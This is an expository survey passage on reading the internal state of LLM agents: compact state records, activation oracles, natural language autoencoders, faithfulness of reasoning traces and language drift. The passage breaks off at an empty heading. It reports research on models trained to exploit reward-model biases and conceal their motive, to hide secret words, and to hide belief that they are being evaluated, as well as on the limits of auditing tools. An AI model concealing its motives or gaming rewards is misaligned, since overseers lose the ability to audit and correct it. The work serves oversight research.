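For agents built on language models, the bottleneck can be text throughout. Such agents usually choose each action after rereading everything that has happened so far. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* replaces this history with a short written record, which a program updates after every step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

Here sₜ is the new record, oₜ the latest observation and aₜ₋₁ the last action. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the task and the current record but not the history.

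An automated search finds the program. It starts from a simple program, and a language model proposes changes. When a new version fails, the model compares the failed episodes with successful ones to identify what information was missing. A program is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90% of the success rate it has with the full history and the record is shorter than the starting program's. Among acceptable programs, those with shorter records rank higher.

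The researchers learned a separate program for each of ten families of household and science tasks, and tested the programs on 254 new tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded in 81.9% of cases with the compact record and 80.2% with its full history, a difference well within the margin of error. The record reduced the text the agent had to read by up to 71%. When the agent received only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length, it succeeded in 71.9% of cases. The programs had thus kept useful information from earlier in the episode.

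In a larger version of the BabyAI world, the program learned to track the agent's heading and position from its moves, and to store the location where the target was last seen. It keeps the position in two variables, x and y. The blindfolded network of Yun and colleagues also tracked the agent's position, but they needed a probe to find it.

For two of the ten families, the search found no program better than one that stores the last 40 steps. In one of these families, no episode could last longer than 40 steps, so the program stored the entire history. That program is readable, but because it leaves nothing out, it can't show what the agent relies on.

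### Which parts of the record the agent uses

For the other eight programs, the researchers first counted how often the agent mentioned each kind of information, either in its written reasoning before acting or in the action itself. They then hid one kind at a time from the agent while the program kept updating the full record.

| Information in the record | Share of mentions, household tasks | Share of mentions, science tasks | Change in success when hidden (percentage points) |
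|---|---|---|---|
| Target or goal | 22.8% | 10.0% | +0.5 |
| Objects and containers | 21.0% | 42.5% | −15.5 |
| Places already searched | 20.4% | 0.0% | −29.1 |
| Current location | 16.3% | 7.3% | −5.2 |
| Recent observations | 10.5% | 10.9% | −29.3 |
| Items carried | 3.8% | 4.8% | −8.5 |
| Last action and its result | 2.8% | 13.4% | −10.0 |
| Progress through the task | 2.4% | 11.1% | −36.1 |

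How often the agent mentioned something was a poor guide to how much it mattered. In the household tasks, the agent mentioned the target most often and its progress least often, but hiding the progress information did the most damage, while hiding the target had no measurable effect. A bottleneck blocks information only if the agent cannot get it another way, and hiding the target had no effect because the agent could still read the goal in the task description.

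The most striking case came from tasks in which the agent had to clean an object and put it somewhere. The record included a flag for each object that was already clean. The agent never mentioned these flags, but hiding them reduced its success rate from 73% to 4%. Without them, it found the right object and kept cleaning it until time ran out. Someone who judged the flags by what the agent said would have deleted them as unnecessary.

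Even a complete and readable record doesn't reveal what the agent would use if it had its full history. The search requires the agent to succeed about as often as before, but not to behave the same way. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* chooses this weaker requirement because most tasks can be solved in several ways and requiring less allows shorter records. A program that stores which cupboards have been searched therefore shows only that this information is enough for success. With the full history, the same model might find the object by a different strategy that doesn't involve tracking searched cupboards.

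The researchers got a similar result when they gave the household programs, unchanged, to a second model, Qwen-3.5-397B, which had played no part in the search. Its overall success rate with the programs was 1.5 percentage points lower than with its full history, again within the margin of error. If the same record works for two different models, it probably reflects what the task requires more than the peculiarities of either model.

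The guarantee applies only until the text enters the model. An observer can read in the record that an object is clean and be sure that the agent has no other information about earlier steps. But how the model interprets the word "clean", and which of its other associations with the word affect the next action, depends on activations that are no easier to read than before.

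## Can another model describe an agent's hidden state in words?

Researchers have built verbalizers, which put another network's activations into words, almost entirely for language models, many of which learned partly by reinforcement.

If a deterministic verbalizer describes two activations differently, the activations must differ. This shows very little, since nearly all activations differ, so the descriptions are useful only if they are true.

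The data processing inequality applies to descriptions just as it does to messages. If a verbalizer that receives only activations correctly writes "key" or "no key" for most of a thousand new corridor episodes, half of them with the key, the activations must carry information about the key. But this conclusion is about the thousand descriptions together and doesn't guarantee any single one. It also depends on a separate record of whether the agent held the key, which researchers have in tests but often lack when they want to learn something new about a model.

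### Answering questions about activations

In 2024, Alexander Pan and two colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. Their training examples came from conversations in which an assistant had been given an instruction about how to behave, such as to act like a pirate. The verbalizer received activations from the conversation and a question, such as what tone the assistant used. The correct answer came from the instruction.

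Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. Each oracle is a copy of the language model it reads, with a small set of extra weights that training adjusts. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder for each activation, then a question in ordinary English. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activations at the placeholders:

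h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖.

Here vᵢ is an activation from the model under study, hᵢ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ, so the oracle receives the direction of vᵢ but not its original length.

The training data contained about a million examples. Some were Pan's questions about instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) just before or after the text that produced the activations. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

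The main tests used models with secrets. In one, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's activations. It did at least as well as such methods on all four main tasks, but on one task a method that uses no activations did better than the oracle.

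Secrets of this kind help answer the common objection that a verbalizer may only recover the text the model has just read. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. The answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracle must have found at least some of them in the activations. Most of its answers were still wrong, though, and it gave them without any sign of doubt.

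### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle needs someone to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbalizer writes a text z about an activation h. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

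L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This is a reconstruction game like those Ben Zion and colleagues analysed, but with an activation in place of a picture. Without further constraints, the two models could develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, list the information a model would need to continue them. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the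 reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to good reconstructions and penalizes it for drifting too far from its starting style. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit, and the model later ended the couplet with that word. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time. This is much stronger evidence than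 a plausible description alone, because the model's behaviour changed in the way the edited text implied.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

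### What NLAs found in audits

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about a fictional study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training. Further training, partly by reinforcement learning, taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

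Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. However, the NLA didn't help them find significantly more of the individual habits.

Some of the NLA's information about the motive may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations it was reading. Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights contained traces of the fictional study. This matters if the auditor wants to know what one particular activation represents, but not if the auditor only wants to know what the model has learned. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a model that was never trained on the invented documents would help separate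 the two sources.

NLAs also produced evidence that models suspect they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 random positions from each response and counted the response if the description of any position showed suspicion. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.6% per description would be enough to flag 26% of responses. But errors probably don't fully explain the result, because the rate was much lower in real conversations. The suspicion also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations or made test questions more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

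NLA descriptions often contain false details, which the researchers call confabulation, and the verbalizer might draw conclusions that go beyond the activation. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. The results depend on the layer as well. In the audited model, an NLA just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, but one two-thirds of the way through did not. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads.

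### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

A text can allow a perfect reconstruction and still mislead every human reader. Suppose a verbalizer writes "no key" whenever the corridor agent holds the key and "key" whenever it doesn't. If the reconstructor has learned the same reversed meanings, it rebuilds the activations as well as it would from accurate descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves more generally that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves the reconstruction score unchanged, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a reader will interpret the text correctly.

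Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the information lies in the meaning of the text and not in odd spellings or word order. But the reversed use of "key" would survive translation, so the check can't show that the meaning is correct.

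The warm start makes a complete reversal unlikely, because both models begin with ordinary English. Invented details are a more common problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they occur, using a language model as a judge in three separate roles. In the first, the judge saw only the NLA's text and answered questions about the source, such as what its topic was or which of ten continuations was the real one. In the second, it also saw the source and checked each claim in the text against it. In the third, it looked for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing.

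The four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models did well in the first test. From their texts, the judge answered 79% to 86% of the classification questions correctly and picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time. But the source contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in those texts. In one case, the source gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The NLA's text correctly indicated that the subject was someone's real name, but it gave three different wrong names.

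These percentages count claims that the source doesn't support, which can include true claims about the model. A correct statement that the model plans to write "rabbit", for example, would count as unsupported if the source hadn't mentioned a rabbit. But claims about the source are the ones researchers can check, and if a verbalizer often gets those wrong, there is little reason to trust its other claims.

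Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three models with the original method. As reconstruction improved, the judge got better at telling similar sources apart, for example whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent it to Alice, but confabulation and poor writing also increased. An index combining confabulation and poor writing correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, so whether confabulation increases may depend on the model or on how researchers count false claims.

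Part of the problem lies in what the reward measures. NLAs rescale activations to length 1, and the reconstructor must give one best guess u for each text. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit the text, the expected squared error is

E ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 u · μ,

so the smallest possible error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. The reward depends only on this average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A true text that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero. The error stays at 2, exactly as if the text had said nothing, and the verbalizer earns no reward for a correct and informative description. Meanwhile, a false name can earn a reward if it moves the guess closer to the activation.

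Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that such partial information counts. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. The table gives the share of claims that the source contradicted or didn't support.

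| Model under study | Released NLA | Retrained with the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation, and for each model, accuracy on the classification questions differed by less than one percentage point between methods. But most claims still lacked support, and Flow-NLA is rewarded for writing anything that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true.

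*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether a careful reader could still use such texts to separate truth from falsehood. The test used short accounts of about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen and Gemma. A judge ranked each true account against false versions that changed one or two claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched the judge's results with shuffled evidence and 100% meant a perfect ranking. A language model that read the NLA's texts scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves.

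The study also examined whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which couldn't be determined from the conversation alone. A second run without the hint showed whether it had. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint. An observer who relied on those texts would have missed the kind of information that makes reading activations worthwhile.

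Some of an NLA's claims are safer to rely on than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring positions. On average, deleting a true claim also damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

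### How much confidence an answer deserves

Oracles give short answers, which are easier to score than an NLA's paragraphs. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses the secret-word task to test whether an observer can tell a good answer from a bad one. It tests four oracles with 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the model under study and three questions for the oracle, for a total of 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Without the activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. All four oracles beat this limit, which shows that the activations contained information about the secret word.

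The researchers compared five ways of measuring confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Separation is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Calibration error | Separation |
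|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer's words | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A forced choice among the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

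An oracle's stated confidence is unreliable. One oracle gave 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer about a model that was hiding the word "blue". When it was sampled 20 times on each question, the correct answer came up in 75% of the samples for its question and the incorrect one in only 10%. Agreement among samples was the most reliable measure of confidence for free-form answers, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling.

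Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time. If training taught it to associate an activation with the wrong word, all 20 samples may repeat the mistake. The calibration was also measured on secret words, so an auditor who asks about goals or beliefs can't assume that 75% agreement means the same thing there.

Forced choice worked best. Nearly all wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret" or "password" instead, or sometimes nothing. When Torrielli and colleagues made them choose from the list in these same cases, the oracles picked the right word a third to a half of the time. So an oracle can extract information that its free answer doesn't show. But someone has to write the list, which is also the main weakness of probes.

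### When a verbalizer leaves something out

If an oracle doesn't mention a feature, that is weak evidence that the activations lack it, because the choice of layer alone can change the result. One of Torrielli's oracles named the secret word in 6% of cases when it read activations from halfway through the model, and in 41% when it read from three-quarters of the way through.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) also found that an oracle trained on a particular model's activations can read that model less well than an oracle trained on a different model's activations. They gave each of several copies of Qwen3-8B one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from each copy, using the same questions.

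In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named a copy's secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on copies with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret. This weakness was specific to the word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a copy with the secret "leaf" assigned much more probability to "moon", and the oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse. The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret, and every oracle did worse on those copies.

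Probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the extra weights from the oracle's middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word rose again.

A likely explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret, which was present throughout its training but never helped it answer a training question. If so, this could be a serious problem for auditing, because a motive that influences everything an agent does would also be present in every training example.

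It may be safer to leave the verbalizer unchanged. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took NLAs built for four original models and applied them, without further training, to copies of those models that had learned to hide one of three words. The NLAs named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered copy and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, but it requires access to a version of the model without the secret.

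### A test with a known hidden belief

Unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation, an agent's beliefs about its situation change. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a test for this harder case. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but to stop discussing evaluations in its written reasoning. The sign then served as a label for whether the model believed it was being evaluated in each response.

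To check the label, the researchers told the model it was not being evaluated. The sign then appeared in less than 1% of responses on every benchmark where they tried this. When they told the model it was being evaluated, the sign became more common on most benchmarks.

They then asked an oracle, trained on the original model, whether the altered model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The oracle read only activations from before the sign appeared. Its best version distinguished responses with the sign from those without it with a median score of 0.632 over four benchmarks (range 0.52 to 0.72), where 0.5 is chance. The best probe reached a median of 0.661, and the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into likely words, reached 0.717. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several settings.

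Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. But the label is also weak, because the sign followed the look of test questions, such as multiple-choice formats, rather than the suspicious intent that the original model sometimes detected in safety tests. The oracles also gave their best results just before the model began to reason, when it may not yet have formed the belief that later produced the sign.

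The results are consistent with the NLA findings on suspicion of testing. Those findings compared groups of responses, and a signal can be clear in a group average even when it is too weak to classify any single response. The new test didn't include NLAs, so how well they would do on single responses is still unknown.

### Agents that play games or control robots

No activation oracle or NLA seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 for the policy network of a game-playing agent or a robot. The existing methods don't transfer directly, because both start with a copy of the model under study, and a copy of a network that plays Sokoban can't write sentences.

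The closest work is *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which connects a separate language model to the chess engine Lc0. A small network turns 1,024 numbers from Lc0's second-to-last layer into 32 vectors that the language model can process like words. The researchers first trained only this network, so that the language model could name the engine's chosen move. The training examples came from the engine's games against itself, so this stage needed no human commentary. They then used reinforcement learning to train both the network and the language model on six tasks, including move prediction and commentary.

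A second version, which received only a text summary of the engine's top moves and their values, did consistently worse, and the gap grew during training. The researchers call this a "verbalization debt". The result shows that the summary left out useful information. A fuller description in words might still have captured it, because a fixed list of moves is very limited. People also preferred the commentary of the version with access to activations. But Harini and colleagues built their system to perform well rather than to audit the engine, and good commentary may draw on the language model's own knowledge of chess.

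Other projects supply parts that a verbalizer for such agents would need. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, describe the strategies behind chess engines' suggestions and propose an objective way to evaluate the descriptions. They found that descriptions made only of chess concepts have limitations, and that language models can't simply replace people as judges. For robots, *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) labels each of a model's internal action codes with the most common verb in the episodes where the code occurs. Such labels could stand in for human text, though they describe what the robot was doing, not what it took into account.

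In a simulated environment, a program could write the training descriptions, as the hand-written rule did for Toquebiau's predators. For the corridor agent, it might label each activation with a description such as "left cell, no key, red wall". An oracle could learn to answer questions about these facts, and an NLA could use the descriptions for its warm start. Predicting the agent's previous and next actions could replace predicting nearby words.

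A verbalizer trained this way would learn to describe the state of the corridor rather than the agent's grouping of states. It would name a wall colour every time, even if the agent's activations contained no information about colour. A simulator makes this error easy to catch. Researchers could repaint the wall, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the description names the new colour. Over many such pairs, a verbalizer that got no colour information from the activations would match the new colour no more often than chance. A simulator provides this ground truth for every state, whereas language-model researchers have to build special test models to get it.

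## Do an agent's stated reasons match what drives its actions?

Agents built on language models can describe their situation without a verbalizer, because they write text themselves. Many write several sentences of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before each action. A trace is easy to read, but it can omit the information the action depended on. For example, the household agent relied on flags for clean objects but never mentioned them.

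Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. Suppose the corridor agent writes "I have the key, so I'll go right" and then goes right. The sentence may have led to the move, or the network's activations may have already determined the move before it produced a sentence to match. A log of sentences and moves would look the same in both cases.

### Acting through the text or alongside it

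*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) studies this problem in self-driving cars. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions as input and outputs movements. The paper's model first writes a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a pair of labels from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs 24 points for the car to pass through over the next six seconds.

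In a model like this, the path can depend on both the text and the image:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) π(a | z, o),

where o is the observation, z the text and a the path. The image can therefore influence the path directly, whatever the text contains. Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if all of that influence passes through the text, one stage at a time:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃).

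Here z₁ is the scene description, z₂ the justification and z₃ the labels. An experimenter can test this by overwriting part of the text and letting the policy continue. If the experimenter changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, even though the image still shows a reason to stay in the lane.

The text of such a policy would be a bottleneck, like the masks that Peng and colleagues gave their robot, so the car could act only on distinctions that the labels make. But no usable driving policy could fully meet this definition, because the list allows fewer than a hundred pairs of labels, and "lane keeping" does not specify how sharply the road bends. A more realistic standard would let the image determine how the car carries out a manoeuvre, but not which manoeuvre it chooses.

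Behavioural faithfulness is easier to test, because it only requires the observation, the text and the path to fit together. Foutter and colleagues use five checks:

1. The scene description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene.
3. The labels match the justification.
4. The path carries out the labels.
5. The path does what the justification claims.

They argue that a mechanistically faithful policy would always pass all five, given a perfect judge. But passing does not prove mechanistic faithfulness, because a policy could choose its path from the image alone and still write a flawless account to go with it.

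### Checking a car's words against its path

Before training their own policy, the researchers compared two versions of an existing driving model, Alpamayo, on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving does not show that the reasoning has improved.

They then built a critic to score consistency. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 40,000 examples, some with deliberately planted contradictions, and a smaller model learned to reproduce its verdicts. In a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward was

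−(average distance from the recorded path) + Σ log c(u, v),

plus a term for correct formatting. Here c(u, v) is the critic's probability that two parts, such as the justification and the path, are consistent. Because the formula adds logarithms, one obvious contradiction costs a lot even if everything else fits.

The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

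| What training rewarded | Average distance from recorded path (m) | Passed all five checks | Path did what the justification claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, rewarding consistency raised the pass rate by 18 percentage points and slightly lowered accuracy. Nearly four in ten traces still failed at least one check. Gemini also graded the final test, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning Gemini's particular standards.

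In another test, the researchers edited hazards such as a fire or a fallen cyclist into 66 images. The policy trained for consistency responded with matching text and movement in five scenes, compared with three for each of the other models. These numbers are too small to rank the models.

In the separate scores for text and movement, the same policy's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the hazard seems to have changed the car's movement without a clear account in the text, so someone who read only the text would have missed a distinction that the policy acted on. The opposite also happened. Faced with a cyclist, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

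### Did the reason exist before the text?

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, looked inside an agent's network for the reasons it gives. The agent, a language model called Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It can decide at once or reason in writing first. Speaking is right at about 13% of points, for one of five reasons, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept.

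Asking for reasons changed the agent's behaviour. Without written reasoning, the original model spoke at 99% of the points where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23%, but the model missed 58% of the points where it should have spoken, up from 3%. Because the same network follows a very different policy without a reasoning trace, the trace can only explain the agent that reasons in writing.

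The researchers trained the reasoning agent with two rewards. The accuracy reward depended only on whether a decision was correct. The faithfulness reward added a bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed a correct decision, which was meant to make decisions depend on the text. Another language model then sorted the stated reasons into the five types. The reasons matched the correct type in 37.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% after training for faithfulness.

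These figures do not measure faithfulness. An agent that writes "someone got the date wrong" may have described the conversation correctly but decided to speak for another reason. The increase is also uncertain. Two people who sorted 120 of the explanations chose the same type in only 38% of cases. When Mendi and Bent repeated the training to measure how far decisions depended on the reasoning, the results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards.

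To find out whether the stated reason existed before the agent wrote it, researchers trained probes to predict the type of reason from the agent's activations just before and just after it wrote the text. The most useful cases are those where the agent stated the wrong reason, because a probe's prediction can then match the correct reason or the stated one, but not both. Each version of the agent had 82 to 89 such cases.

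| Agent | Position of the probe | Matches correct reason | Matches stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Before the text | 35% | 26% |
| Before reinforcement learning | After the text | 20% | 40% |
| Trained for accuracy | Before the text | 20% | 51% |
| Trained for accuracy | After the text | 14% | 51% |
| Trained for faithfulness | Before the text | 37% | 29% |
| Trained for faithfulness | After the text | 20% | 39% |

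In the original agent and the one trained for faithfulness, the probes favoured the stated reason only after the text. Mendi and Bent take this as a sign that the agent builds its reason while writing rather than reading it from an earlier internal state. They report the pattern for all three agents, but the figures for the one trained for accuracy don't show it. For that agent, the probes' match with the stated reason was 51% both before and after the text, although the sample was too small to establish a preference for the stated reason in either position.

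A probe placed after the text may recover only the text. Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the activations at the end carry information about what it has just written. Suppose the corridor agent flips a coin to decide whether to write "I want the key" or "I want the door". Before it writes, its activations contain no information about which sentence will come. Afterwards, a probe could identify the sentence every time, but it would only be detecting the agent's words, which an observer might mistake for evidence of its goal.

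Probing an agent before it writes avoids this mistake but may be too early. If the agent works out its reason as it writes, the probe can't detect that reason, even though the reason may guide the action that follows.

The results from the probes for the decision itself are consistent with this possibility. Before the agent wrote its reasoning, the probes scored 0.66 at predicting whether it would speak, barely above the 0.63 of a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes did no better three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.98 at the end. This late rise has the same weakness, because by then the agent may have written down its decision.

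Changing the text gives better evidence, as it did for invented messages. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 28% of decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. Much of the effect of cutting therefore comes from disrupting the usual format, which pushes the agent back towards speaking all the time. Still, half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did, so its content had some influence. The faithfulness reward had no filler control, so an agent could earn it by depending on the presence of text rather than its content.

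### What reinforcement learning does to the wording

Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no direct incentive to reason in ordinary English. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure a model's departure from human language as

LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where P is the distribution of what people would write in response to a prompt x, π is the model's distribution, and D is the KL divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding correct answers sets no limit on this drift, because any wording that leads to the same answer earns the same reward. Training on example texts does set a limit, since the model scores worse as it makes the wording of the examples less probable.

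They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach. The measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so the proof doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance. A model that never makes a mistake gives zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes write, and this alone makes the divergence infinite, even though every sentence of its reasoning could still be plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, ordinary human reasoning followed by the right answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. That reply doesn't apply to problems where people reason correctly and slip only at the end.

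Sullivan and Koller trained copies of three small language models on school maths problems, some from worked solutions and others by reinforcement from final answers alone. Other language models then read the beginning of each solution, without the question, and guessed what answer it would reach. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse for solutions from the copies trained by reinforcement, even when both kinds of copy were about equally accurate at solving the problems. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. The evidence for this as a general rule is thin, because they tested only three models on one set of problems.

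The observed drift was mild, but it affected what words referred to. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", using the phrase for the price of the grooming, and reached the correct answer, $70. In another problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. Gemma correctly gave Amy 70, then wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, added 20 and reached the correct combined total of 120. Anyone who used this text to find how many friends the model assigned to Lily would get the wrong number.

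Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's solutions when they were trained by reinforcement learning than when they were trained on examples. The wording of the solutions had changed differently in each reinforcement learning run, much as agents that invent codes invent a different one each time.

Sullivan and Koller tested whether the models used what they wrote by replacing the reasoning for each problem with reasoning of similar length that the same model had written for other problems. They then measured the probability of the original answer. It fell in every model, whereas it would have changed little if the text had only given the network time to compute. After reinforcement learning, the drop was roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama, 0.3 to 0.5 for Gemma and 0.8 to 0.9 for Qwen.

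The words therefore affect the answer, though not necessarily through their ordinary meaning. Reasoning from another problem contains different numbers, which could change the answer regardless of how the model interprets the surrounding words. A more specific test would change "cost of the dog" to "cost of the grooming", keep the numbers and check whether the answer stays the same.

### Right answers from invalid steps

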